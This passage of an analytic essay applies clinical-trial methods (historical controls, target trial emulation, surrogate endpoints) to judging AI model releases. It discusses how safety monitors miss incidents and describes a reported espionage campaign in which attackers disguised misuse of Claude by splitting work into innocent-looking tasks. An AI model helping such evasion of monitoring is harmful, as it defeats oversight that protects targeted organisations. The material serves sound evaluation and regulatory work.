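| Important patient characteristics have a similar distribution | The mix of users and tasks is similar |
| The same organisation did both studies, with largely the same investigators | The same developer reviewed the incidents, with largely the same staff |
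| Nothing else suggests that the results would differ | No new attack technique or rival release arrived in between |

Pocock wanted to add old controls to a new randomised control group so that researchers could assign fewer new patients to it, which is a more modest use than replacing a trial. Hatswell and colleagues observe that even for this purpose, historical data only occasionally meet his conditions exactly. They prefer that the analyst answer a list of questions about how two studies differ, then decide whether to adjust for the differences or discard the old data. A developer comparing two of its own models will usually meet the fifth condition but will often struggle to meet the others.

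### How historical controls have performed

*Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) compared randomised trials of six therapies with studies of the same therapies that used historical controls. The new therapy did better in 44 of the 56 historically controlled studies (79%), but in only 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%). Treated patients fared about equally well in both kinds of study, but the historical controls fared worse than the randomised ones, which accounted for much of the apparent benefit. Adjusting for known differences between patients, where possible, barely changed the results. Some of the randomised trials were probably too small to detect a real benefit, so the gap is not entirely due to bias in the historical studies.

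For a more direct test, Pocock collected 19 cases in which the same hospitals ran two consecutive trials in the same cancer and carried one treatment over from the first to the second. Because the treatment was identical, the two groups' results should have differed only by chance. According to Peto and colleagues, 10 of the 19 comparisons had a p-value below 0.2, when chance would produce about four, and three had a p-value below 0.02, when chance would usually produce none. Testing Treatments (2015) describes comparisons of this kind in which differences in death rates on the same treatment ranged from 24% better to 46% worse.

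Peto and colleagues thought a prudent reader would put the chance of a substantial hidden bias in any historical comparison at 5 or 10% at least. If so, no such study can deliver a true p-value below 0.05, whatever the calculation shows. More patients would not help, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. An AI developer may have data from hundreds of millions of sessions, so its historical comparisons can look extremely precise and still be wrong.

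Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, estimated the bias that historical controls would have introduced in childhood cancer trials. Before a trial starts, its planners must state how well they expect the control group to do, and they generally base this on past results. Moroz and colleagues treated that expectation as the historical control the planners would have used if they hadn't randomised, and compared it with the actual results of 47 control groups. Thirty-four did better than expected, 12 did worse, and one did exactly as expected. On average, the control groups did 3.8 percentage points better than expected (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 7.0). The median benefit of the new treatments was 2.0 points against the real controls and 6.5 points against the expected ones.

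Adding the average gap of 3.8 points to every historical control would often make things worse, because the individual gaps ran from 23 points worse to 34 points better. One weakness of the study is that a planner's assumption may be a rough guess, and a careful researcher who matched old patients to new ones might have come closer. Sacks, Chalmers and Smith's experience with adjustment suggests the improvement would be limited.

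### Drift, selection and changed diagnosis

Hatswell and colleagues define drift as a difference between historical and current data that may arise from, for example, general improvements in supportive care. A cancer patient today may live longer than one ten years ago because antibiotics have improved, even if the new cancer drug has no effect. The disease can also change, as when bacteria become resistant. In *Real‐world evidence to support regulatory decision‐making for medicines*, Burcu, Dreyer and colleagues (2020) therefore prefer controls from the same period, even when researchers can't randomise. When only old data exist, they suggest checking whether the result changes if the most recent years are given more weight.

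Selection is harder to see, because doctors may leave a few very ill patients out of the new group without realising it, and this can make a big difference to the group's death rate. Researchers can match patients on what they have measured, but, as *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* puts it, historical controls almost assume "that you know all you will need to know" about what determines patients' responses. To check for selection, Peto and colleagues suggest comparing only the patients who survived the first six months, and only from that point on. If the new group's advantage disappears, and the treatment should have gone on working, the most likely explanation is that the new group started with fewer acutely ill patients.

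Changes in diagnosis can raise survival rates even when no patient lives longer. Suppose that eight of ten patients with early-stage cancer will survive for five years, and two of ten with late-stage cancer. A hospital then buys a better scanner, which shows that two of the "early" patients have cancer that has already spread. One of the two will survive. The doctors move both into the late-stage group. Survival rises from 80% to 87.5% in the early group (seven of eight) and from 20% to 25% in the late group (three of twelve). Both rates are higher than in the hospital's old records, but the same ten people survive. Doctors call this stage migration, and *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* lists it among the biases to account for.

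### Large effects and well-known diseases

US drug rules nevertheless recognise historical controls as legitimate. In its final guidance on rare diseases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically reserves controls from outside the trial for effects that are "large and self evident" or for diseases whose course doctors understand well, as Schneider (2024) reported in *FDA issues final guidance on rare disease drug development*. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from June, sets out more detailed conditions. The natural history of the disease should be well defined. The treated and control groups should be very similar, their other treatments should be too, and observation should start at a comparable point. The outcome should be objective, and it should be defined and measured the same way in both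 groups. The effect should be so large that bias is unlikely to account for all of it.

Insulin met that last requirement easily. Doctors already knew that children with diabetes died without treatment. In January 1922 they injected Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old boy with diabetes, with an extract of animal pancreas. His blood sugar fell and he survived, and six more patients responded well in February, according to *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials*.

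*External controls for rare disease drug development* (Hughes, Beretich and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern example in detail: Zolgensma, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy. In the main trial, 20 of 22 treated infants (91%) were alive without permanent ventilation at 13.6 months, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) in an earlier study of untreated infants. A second study of untreated infants had found that the disease took a similar course. Selection could explain the difference only if the doctors had somehow recruited mostly the rare infants who would have done well anyway.

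Eflornithine, a drug for the childhood cancer neuroblastoma, had a smaller effect and needed a much better control group. The FDA compared 90 treated patients with 270 patients from an earlier trial, matched on 11 characteristics. The treated patients died at about a third of the rate of the controls (hazard ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.70). Rivera (2024), an FDA official, writes in *Externally Controlled Trials in Oncology* that the drug's approval was the first for cancer to rest mainly on an externally controlled trial, and that the agency still strongly prefers randomised trials for outcomes such as survival.

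Such approvals are not rare outside cancer. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) found 45 between 2000 and 2019 in a selection of other disease areas. An external control is any comparison group from outside the trial, whether from an earlier period or the same one. In 44% of these cases it came from past records of the disease's course, and in 33% it was the patients' own condition before treatment. These approvals show that regulators will accept the method, but the review counted only approvals, so nobody can tell from it how many applications with external controls failed, or how many of the 45 drugs would have done as well in a randomised trial. The research team included staff of BioMarin, a drug company with an interest in the method.

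A historical control that works well for measuring a benefit may also provide little information about harm. The FDA approved Skysona, a gene therapy for a fatal brain disease, in 2022. In a later analysis, 72% of treated boys survived without major disability, compared with 43% of matched boys from old records. Hughes and colleagues report that 10 of the 67 treated patients had developed a blood cancer by August 2025. Records of the disease could show what happens to untreated boys, but not what harm a new treatment might cause. Similarly, a developer's incident log for its old model has no entries for a kind of harm that only the new model can cause.

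### Comparing a new model with the last one

Historical controls are least suited to supporting a claim that a new model is "no riskier than the last." The approvals above involved differences so large that only an enormous bias could have explained them. A developer who claims near-equality is asserting little or no difference, and an ordinary amount of bias can hide a 10 or 20% increase in risk. Rivera says the suitability of an external control depends partly on whether a trial aims to show that a treatment is better or only that it is not much worse.

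An AI developer that has kept last year's model can rerun it, whereas a hospital can't treat its 2016 patients again. For benchmarks, attacks on a replica control system and automated red-teaming, the developer therefore rarely has a good reason to rely on last year's scores. It should test both models now, with the same tools, time limits and graders. If the old score came from a weaker set of tools, the new model's gain may be due to the tools. Human red-teamers learn, so a team that spent 300 hours on the old model will probably attack the new one more skilfully. It is better to assign fresh testers to the two models at random.

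Comparing a new model with its predecessor is harder once real people use them, because the users change between releases. Some will be attackers who have moved over from a rival that tightened its safeguards, and others will be companies that have since connected the model to their email or payment systems. The developer may have banned the worst accounts. It may also have installed a more sensitive monitor, which records more incidents but makes the average one look milder because many of the extra incidents are trivial. Better scanners had the same effect on cancer statistics. In medicine, the bias in comparisons with past patients has mostly favoured the new treatment, since care tends to improve. With AI, the bias could go either way, because better defences make a new model look safer and more skilful attackers make it look more dangerous.

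Suppose the old model had 40 incidents per million sessions last quarter, and the new one has 28 this quarter. The developer announces a 30% reduction. However, it has also kept a small holdback group on the old model, and that group's rate this quarter is 30. The old model's rate has fallen by 25%, although nobody changed the model. The rate would therefore have fallen to 30 without the new model, which accounts only for the further drop from 30 to 28, or about 7%.

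The table adds the uncertainty, assuming 100 million sessions in each quarter, with this quarter's split into 95 million on the new model and five million in the holdback group.

| Old model's rate comes from | Old rate | New rate | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 40 | 28 | −30% | −33% to −26% |
| The holdback group, this quarter | 30 | 28 | −7% | −21% to +10% |

The historical comparison has the narrower interval but gives the wrong answer. The concurrent comparison is much less precise because five million sessions produce only about 150 incidents, and it can't rule out that the new model is 10% worse. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat incidents as independent, when one user can cause dozens. If the holdback rate had been 24, the new model would have been about 17% worse than the old one, but the developer's records would still have shown a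 30% improvement.

A developer can avoid this mistake by keeping a small, randomly chosen share of customers on the old model. Peto and colleagues suggested a similar compromise to doctors who were set on using historical controls: give two-thirds of patients the new treatment and randomise the other third to the old one. They wanted a third because trials are small. An AI service with a hundred million sessions can use a far smaller share, although the five million in this example would be too few to reliably detect a 10% difference. Without such a group, the developer could use customers who chose to stay on the old model, but cautious companies may upgrade late and may also have fewer incidents on any model.

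Even a perfect holdback group doesn't correct for a monitor that detects incidents better on one model than on the other. If the monitor catches 80% of the old model's incidents but only 60% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model's mistakes are subtler, recorded rates of 30 for the old model and 28 for the new one correspond to true rates of 37.5 and about 46.7. The new model's true incident rate is then 24% higher, although its recorded rate is lower. Reviewers could estimate how much the monitor misses by reading a random sample of sessions from both models without knowing which model produced each.

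The developer should also decide what to compare, and how, before seeing the new model's results. In draft guidance on externally controlled drug trials, the FDA recommended choosing the external control group and the analysis in advance, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Guidance Allows Alternative Data Sources for External Control Arms*. Otherwise, a developer with four earlier models and two years of logs could make the new model look good by comparing it with the worst quarter of the worst model.

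A regulator should still take a historical comparison seriously when it shows a sudden large increase. If incidents jump from 40 per million to 400 in the week after a release, drift is an unlikely explanation, and waiting for a holdback group to confirm the increase would be foolish. The FDA's condition about large effects supports acting on such a jump, but it doesn't similarly support a developer whose incident rate has stayed flat.

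### When every release is slightly worse

A regulator might allow a release if the new model is at most 10% riskier than the one before, which is about the smallest difference the holdback group in the example could have ruled out. If the original model's risk is 100 and each release is 10% worse than the last, the next five have risks of 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161. Every release passes, but the fifth is 61% riskier than the original. After eight releases, the risk has more than doubled. If the number of sessions also triples over the first five releases, the number of incidents is nearly five times what it was.

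Statisticians call this problem biocreep. It arises in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, small losses in effectiveness can add up until an approved drug barely works. Five deteriorations in a row may be unlikely for AI models, because some will be safer than their predecessors, but a regulator who compares each model only with the one before it could not detect such a decline.

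The obvious remedy is a fixed reference model. Every new model is then compared with the same old one, and the 10% becomes an allowance for the whole series. The reference has to run alongside the new model, at least on the tests and preferably with a small group of users too, because its incident rate from two years ago is only a historical control. This gets harder as the reference ages, because customers won't want to use it, its safeguards will need repairs that change it, and newer tools may not work with it. A regulator could replace the reference every year or two, provided that the replacement has had its own full assessment and the regulator carries forward the part of the allowance already used.

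The earlier system used as the reference must also be acceptably safe. The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial can mean that both drugs work or that neither does, so the claim that a new drug works depends on good earlier evidence for the existing one. Similarly, showing that a model is no riskier than the last one doesn't establish that either is safe, and this problem is worse when the comparison is with a competitor's model. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was relevant to the effect of one bypass. As a general rule for releases, such comparisons would let each company justify its release by pointing to the others' most recent models, and one company keeping its own reference fixed would not stop accepted risk from rising across the industry.

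Developers can sign the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory may do less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk. Broadly, the new model must not create a materially different route to harm, it must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. The reference model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

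The requirement for a full assessment is valuable because, on a natural reading, it prevents a model that qualified by comparison from serving as the reference for the next one. The exception for older models is harder to defend, since being on the market is not evidence of safety. The code also lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, so somebody has to judge which gains are minor.

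The developer in the water-utility example could not use a comparison with its old model to address the risk of hacking, because the new model scored well above the old one at finding software flaws. For the same reason, the regulator should give the old model's year without incidents almost no weight in predicting what a stronger model will do.

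## Learning from records of actual use

Once people begin using a new model, the developer collects records about that model instead of its predecessor, and may cite them as a reason to admit more users or lift a restriction. Drug regulators use the term "real-world evidence" for conclusions drawn from data that ordinary use produces, such as insurance claims or usage logs. The groups in such a study can come from the same months, so drift is less of a problem than with historical controls. However, nobody assigned people to the groups. Doctors choose drugs and customers choose models, often for reasons related to the outcome.

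Medical researchers know quite a lot about how far to trust such records, because many drugs have been tested in randomised trials and also appear in years of insurance claims. Researchers can check whether analysing the claims would have led to the same result as the trial.

### Writing down the trial first

In target trial emulation, researchers describe the randomised trial that would answer their question, then imitate each part of it with existing records. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, list the parts: who may enter, which treatments the trial compares, how people get them, when follow-up starts and ends, what counts as an outcome, and which effect to estimate. The data must be able to support the imagined trial, so, for example, researchers can only specify outcomes that the records contain.

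Suppose a developer offers its old and new models in the same menu and wants to know which model's agents more often delete customers' files without permission. The table compares the trial it could have run with the closest match in its logs.

| Part of the trial | What the trial would do | What the developer does with its logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Enrol companies that run agents on the old model and have never used the new one | Pick accounts that fit this description in a given week, using only what the logs showed by then |
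| Comparison | Assign each company a model by lot | Compare companies that switch that week with similar companies that don't, matched on size, industry, past incidents and the tools their agents can use |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The same day for both groups |
| Outcome | Reviewers count unauthorised deletions without knowing the model | Reviewers do the same with sampled sessions |
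| Analysis | Keep each company in its assigned group for 60 days | Keep each company in its starting group for 60 days, even if it changes models |

The developer can repeat this for every week of the year. A company that stays on the old model in March counts as a non-switcher for March, and if it switches in May, it counts as a switcher from then on.

The start of follow-up is the easiest part to get wrong. In a randomised trial, a patient qualifies, gets a treatment and comes under observation at almost the same time, but researchers using a database have to line up those three events themselves. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies, 70% of which had at least one bias from such design choices.

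Even a carefully designed observational study lacks random assignment, so unmeasured differences between the groups may still bias its results. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* describes this as the only unavoidable difference between such a study and the imagined trial it imitates. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects that the word "emulation" suggests a closer likeness to a trial than such data can achieve. That seems right, and a reviewer shouldn't give a study extra credit for using the label.

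### How the groups come to differ

Confounding by indication occurs when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. Doctors tend to prescribe the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a strong drug can appear to cause deaths that it only failed to prevent. Similarly, a company that has just been hacked may buy the most capable model for its security team. If the company is hacked again, the new breach will appear in the logs alongside that model.

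Healthy-user bias usually makes a preventive drug look more effective than it is. People who take a drug to prevent illness are often richer and more careful about their health than people who don't, so they would have been healthier even without it. The first companies to adopt a new model may likewise have better engineers and better backups, so their records could make the model look safer than it would be elsewhere.

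Immortal time bias comes from how researchers count follow-up time, and it can appear even when the groups are otherwise identical. Immortal time is a period of follow-up that people had to survive to be counted in a particular group. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) explains the bias with a Canadian study of 22,620 patients who had left hospital after treatment for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The study counted patients as users of inhaled steroids from the day they left hospital if they filled a prescription within 90 days. Users died at a rate 29% lower than non-users.

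If a patient filled a first prescription on day 60, the study counted the previous 59 days as time on the drug, even though the patient had to survive them to fill it. A patient who meant to fill one but died on day 10 was counted as a non-user. Suissa shows the effect with rounded numbers. Each group has 12,000 patients followed for nine months on average, or 9,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for a year). If users wait 45 days on average for their first prescription, 1,500 of their 9,000 person-years come before they take the drug.

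| How the time is counted | Group | Deaths | Person-years | Deaths per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From leaving hospital | Users | 1,000 | 9,000 | 11.1 |
| | Non-users | 1,400 | 9,000 | 15.6 |
| Untreated time moved to the non-users | Users | 1,000 | 7,500 | 13.3 |
| | Non-users | 1,400 | 10,500 | 13.3 |

The first method gives a rate ratio of 0.71, and the second gives 1.00, meaning no benefit. Suissa assumed the 45-day delay for illustration, but in real records from another Canadian province the ratio likewise rose, from 0.69 to 1.00, once the researchers counted the time correctly. A later randomised trial with 6,112 patients also found no reduction in deaths among patients given the steroid alone.

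An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose it labels an account an "agent user" if the customer turned on agent features at any time in the quarter, and counts every account from the first day. An account banned for fraud in week two can't turn on agent features in week eight, so most of the early bans are counted in the other group, which makes agent features appear to prevent fraud.

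### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone therapy is the best-known case in which records and a trial led to opposite conclusions. Millions of women took oestrogen, often with a progestin, for menopausal symptoms, and studies repeatedly found less heart disease among them. Suissa cites a 1998 pooled analysis of these studies, which estimated that users of the combined therapy had 0.66 times the heart disease risk of non-users (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84).

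*Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) then reported the Women's Health Initiative's randomised trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. Women assigned to the hormones had 1.29 times the rate of coronary heart disease of those assigned to placebo (1.02 to 1.63). The investigators later revised this to 1.18 (0.95 to 1.45), so the trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than for a harm.

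Healthy-user bias could explain why the earlier studies of hormone therapy disagreed with the trials. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* notes that a woman's decision to take hormones may have been tied to unmeasured influences on her health, and that one study got results similar to the trials' by adjusting for socioeconomic status. The earlier studies also had what epidemiologists call prevalent user bias. Many of the women had already been taking hormones for years when follow-up began. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones were less likely to be among them, so the studies compared women who had survived the early risk with everyone else.

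The Women's Health Initiative also followed 53,054 women who decided for themselves whether to take hormones, a third of whom were taking the combined therapy at the start. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) compared them with the women in the trial. After adjustment for age alone, the hazard ratios (which compare how fast events occur in two groups) for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39 to 48% lower than in the trial. The hazard tended to fall the longer a woman had been taking hormones, and most of the data outside the trial came from long-term users. Once the researchers allowed for time since starting hormones and for confounding, the two sets of results were fairly similar, though some difference remained for stroke.

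*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the studies that had originally suggested that hormones protect against heart disease. It treated the study's records as a sequence of small trials, each comparing women who started hormones with women who didn't. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). The paper concluded that differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause could largely explain the remaining gap with the randomized trial.

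Better design removed most of the false benefit, but both teams already knew the trial's answer, and we cannot know whether they would have chosen the same analyses in 2001. Experts still emphasise different flaws in the early studies. Suissa finds immortal time in several of them, while Hansford and colleagues stress prevalent users. A regulator in 2001 would have seen many studies that agreed, but this agreement gave little protection against error because the studies shared the same flaws. The dispute over the drugs' effects on the heart continues. US health officials cited studies with apparent heart benefits when they removed the cardiovascular warning from these drugs, according to Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy*.

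### Imitating 32 trials with insurance claims

A fairer test is to write down the analysis before looking at the outcomes, and to do this for many trials. The FDA-funded RCT-DUPLICATE project did so for 30 completed drug trials and two that were still running. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. The researchers used three US insurance claims databases to compare people starting one drug with people starting another, matching the two groups on more than 100 characteristics. They registered each protocol in advance. They chose trials that claims data seemed able to imitate, so the results show roughly the best the method can do.

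| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closely imitated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trial results (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91) | 0.93 (0.79 to 0.97) | 0.53 (0.00 to 0.83) |
| Same verdict on statistical significance, in full or in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

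A correlation of 0.82 means that drugs with larger effects in the trials usually had larger effects in the claims too, though the two estimates for a drug could still differ. The correlation also depends heavily on a few points, since removing one or two possible outliers gave values from 0.44 to 0.86.

Checks against two diabetes trials show that matching reduced the bias in insurance claims data but did not remove it. In the LEADER trial, the drug cut serious heart problems by 13% (hazard ratio 0.87). The raw claims suggested a cut of 43%, which matching reduced to 18%, close to the trial result. In the SAVOR-TIMI trial, the drug made no difference (hazard ratio 1.00), but the raw claims suggested a cut of 35%, and a false benefit of 19% remained after matching. The researchers had compared this new drug with much cheaper old ones, and claims contain little information about patients' wealth,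 so matching could not fully account for it.

The researchers also checked outcomes for which they already knew the answer. One blood-thinning drug should have made no difference to pneumonia, but patients who took the drug had 17% fewer hospital stays for pneumonia, which suggests they were healthier to begin with. Of 35 such checks, 83% came out as expected. An AI developer could do the same by comparing something the model can't affect, such as how often the companies that use it pay their bills late. If companies on the new model also pay more promptly, they were probably better run before they switched.

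The correlation of 0.93 deserves the least weight, although it is the figure that advocates of real-world evidence would most like to quote. The team defined a close imitation after running into difficulties with particular trials. Someone who knows that a pair disagreed will look harder for a difference in design and usually find one, but may overlook a similar difference in a pair that agreed. Sorting the pairs afterwards can therefore move failures into the "others" column even when the design did not cause them. Wang and Schneeweiss called the analysis exploratory.

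Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results*, found that whether a pair was labelled close explained little of the disagreement in 29 of the pairs. Three differences explained nearly all of it: treatment that began in hospital, where claims don't record drugs; trials that made patients stop an existing medicine; and drugs that took a long time to work. But they chose this set of three from 1,024 possible combinations of ten characteristics after seeing the results, so their explanation also needs testing on new trials.

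A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives the idea some support. It applied the existing definition of closeness to 106 pairs from 49 studies. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close pairs. Still, 29 of the pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Researchers who already knew a trial's result may also have left emulations that didn't match it unpublished.

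Predicting a trial's result before it is known avoids most of these problems. RCT-DUPLICATE did so for seven trials, six of which had results by the time of Wang and Schneeweiss (2026), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*. In four of the six, the difference between the prediction and the trial's result was small enough to be chance. One of the other two trials compared blood thinners, and the team had classed its imitation of that trial as close. The same drug did better in the claims data as in the trial, but its advantage was smaller (0.67 against 0.44 in the trial). Six trials is a small sample, but four out of six is probably the most trustworthy figure available. It suggests that a careful study of a well-chosen question usually comes close to the trial's result, but that nobody can be sure beforehand which studies will not.

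### What AI developers' logs have shown

Researchers have published several large studies of real AI use since 2025, but most describe behaviour without estimating the effect of a release. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations without anyone reading them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025. A reviewer can learn from this study who is exposed to a model and for what purpose, but nothing about attackers, partly because the sample excluded banned accounts.

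In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs or push the user into decisions against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. This is a proper rate because the total number of conversations is known, but it measures only the potential for harm, since the researchers could rarely see what users did next. Such cases also became more common over time, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the people sending feedback had changed.

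Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions that customers' software had taken through its models. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Here too, a model classified the actions. Anthropic mostly saw single actions rather than whole jobs, so an action that looked harmless may have been one step in a harmful job.

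Self-selection can make cause and effect hard to separate even inside a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomised 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks, but let them decide how long to spend. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The random assignment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't cover the amount of use.

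Reviewers face the same difficulty whenever users choose their own model. Target trial emulation helps if the developer knows why customers switch. The developer often knows customers' size, industry and past behaviour, but is much less likely to know their intentions, which matter most for misuse.

### Incident reports and hidden misuse

One good incident report may reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for, but a count of reports is easy to misread. If reports rise from 40 to 80 in a year while use grows fourfold, the number of reports per session has halved. If news coverage has also made people more likely to notice and report the problem, the true rate of incidents may have fallen even further. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents don't solve this unless someone also counts the sessions and defines an incident consistently.

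Many harms also happen where the developer can't observe them. A log may contain a convincing scam letter to a bank customer but no record that the customer lost money. Drug researchers can often link prescriptions to hospital stays and deaths because the same insurer pays for the drugs and the hospital care. No comparable record links a conversation with an AI system to a fraud victim or a failed water pump. If the developer's customers agreed, it could match its logs to their security records, but this would cover only harm to those customers, not to other people. If anyone can download a model's weights, there may be no central log of its use.

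Records of use are less reliable for detecting misuse because attackers deliberately disguise what they are doing. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. The attackers posed as employees of a legitimate security company and split the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic caught them, but a case like this can't show how many others it missed. A fall in detected misuse may mean that attackers have given up or that they have become more careful.

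A developer can roughly estimate how much misuse it misses by staging some of its own. Suppose it hires testers to run 40 disguised attacks through ordinary accounts, and its monitors catch 12, or 30%. If the monitors caught 15 real attacks over the same period, the true number might be around 50. This assumes that real attackers are as easy to catch as hired ones. They are probably harder to catch, so 50 is more likely to be too low than too high, but it is still a much better figure to give a regulator than 15.

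The company that sells the model also holds the data. It decides what to log, how long to keep it, what to call an incident and which findings to publish. By contrast, the insurance databases used in RCT-DUPLICATE belonged to organisations that didn't make the drugs. Privacy makes it hard to publish conversations, but it doesn't prevent independent checking. Wang and Schneeweiss couldn't share patients' records either, so they offered to consider requests from other researchers to reproduce the findings inside their own system. A regulator could ask developers to make the same offer and to register a protocol before anyone looks at the outcomes.

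### From limited access to wider access

Records of actual use exist only after people have used the system, so they can justify expanding a release but never the first release. The earliest users have to rely on tests, trials with volunteers and any other evidence the developer gathered beforehand.

An early release provides better evidence for a wider one when the next users resemble the first. For example, the developer of Mythos 5 could use its trusted partners' logs to measure how often the model damaged systems by accident or refused reasonable requests. The results would be good evidence for admitting more security teams of the same kind, but poor evidence for admitting the public. Vetting the partners deliberately excludes the people most likely to cause harm, which creates a healthy-user bias.

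A method that Wang and Schneeweiss proposed for extending approved drugs to new uses could help with the smaller steps. Researchers first use records to imitate a completed trial of the original use, and measure how far their result differs from the trial's. They then study the new use with the same data and methods, and correct for a similar error. An AI developer could begin with a randomised staged rollout, check whether an ordinary analysis of its logs gives the same result, and rely on the logs for the next group only if the two results match.

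The method's weakness is that it assumes the error stays the same, which nobody can test without running the second trial. The team tried it on semaglutide, a diabetes drug, using the error found in a trial of the injection to correct the estimate for a trial of the tablet. In one version of the analysis, the records slightly overstated the benefit of the injection but understated that of the tablet, so the correction made the tablet estimate less accurate. Those trials tested the same drug in similar patients, and moving from vetted companies to anyone who can pay is a much larger change.

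In the water-utility example, the regulator could let a few hundred vetted companies use the new model for three months. Their logs would provide a good deal of evidence about accidents, and might well justify admitting a few thousand similar companies. But the logs would provide almost no evidence about the small group with modest skills that worried the regulator, because nobody in that group would have had an account.

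## Relying on proxies when the outcome cannot be observed

The regulator cannot learn from a trial or a year of logs whether a small group will use the new model to shut down a water utility. The developer therefore has to measure something else, such as performance on a benchmark, and argue that it predicts the harm. This kind of measurement is called a proxy, or a surrogate endpoint in medical research.

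Blood pressure is a familiar example of a proxy. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, as Ellenberg explained in *Surrogate endpoints* (1993), but trials have amply shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes. A company with a new blood-pressure drug therefore only has to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

### How strong a proxy can be

The weakest proxies only correlate with the outcome. People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer than people who don't, but taking away their lighters would not lower their risk. A proxy is reasonably likely to predict the outcome if researchers can also explain how one leads to the other and have some evidence that the explanation is right. A proxy is validated when changes in it have reliably tracked changes in the outcome, preferably across many trials and several treatments. Blood pressure has been validated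 this way, but hardly any measurement in AI testing has.

The statistician Ross Prentice, who later worked on the comparison of hormone studies, gave validation an exact meaning in 1989. Under his definition, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check this through four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists:

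- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
- Once researchers account for the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the true outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points and halves the number of strokes. If people whose pressure fell by ten points for other reasons had only a quarter fewer strokes, the drug must also be preventing strokes in some other way. The extra effect is beneficial here, but it could equally have been harmful.

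*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria important in concept but of limited use in practice. The criteria also require a trial that measured the true outcome, so nobody can use them to validate a surrogate for a harm that no trial has observed. For such a harm, the most anyone can show is probably that a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict it.

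### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed one of several drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because they assumed that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. This surrogate seemed convincing because patients who had frequent irregular beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the assumption. Researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed, 1,727 of the first 2,309. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone they randomised. Half stayed on the drug and half got a placebo.

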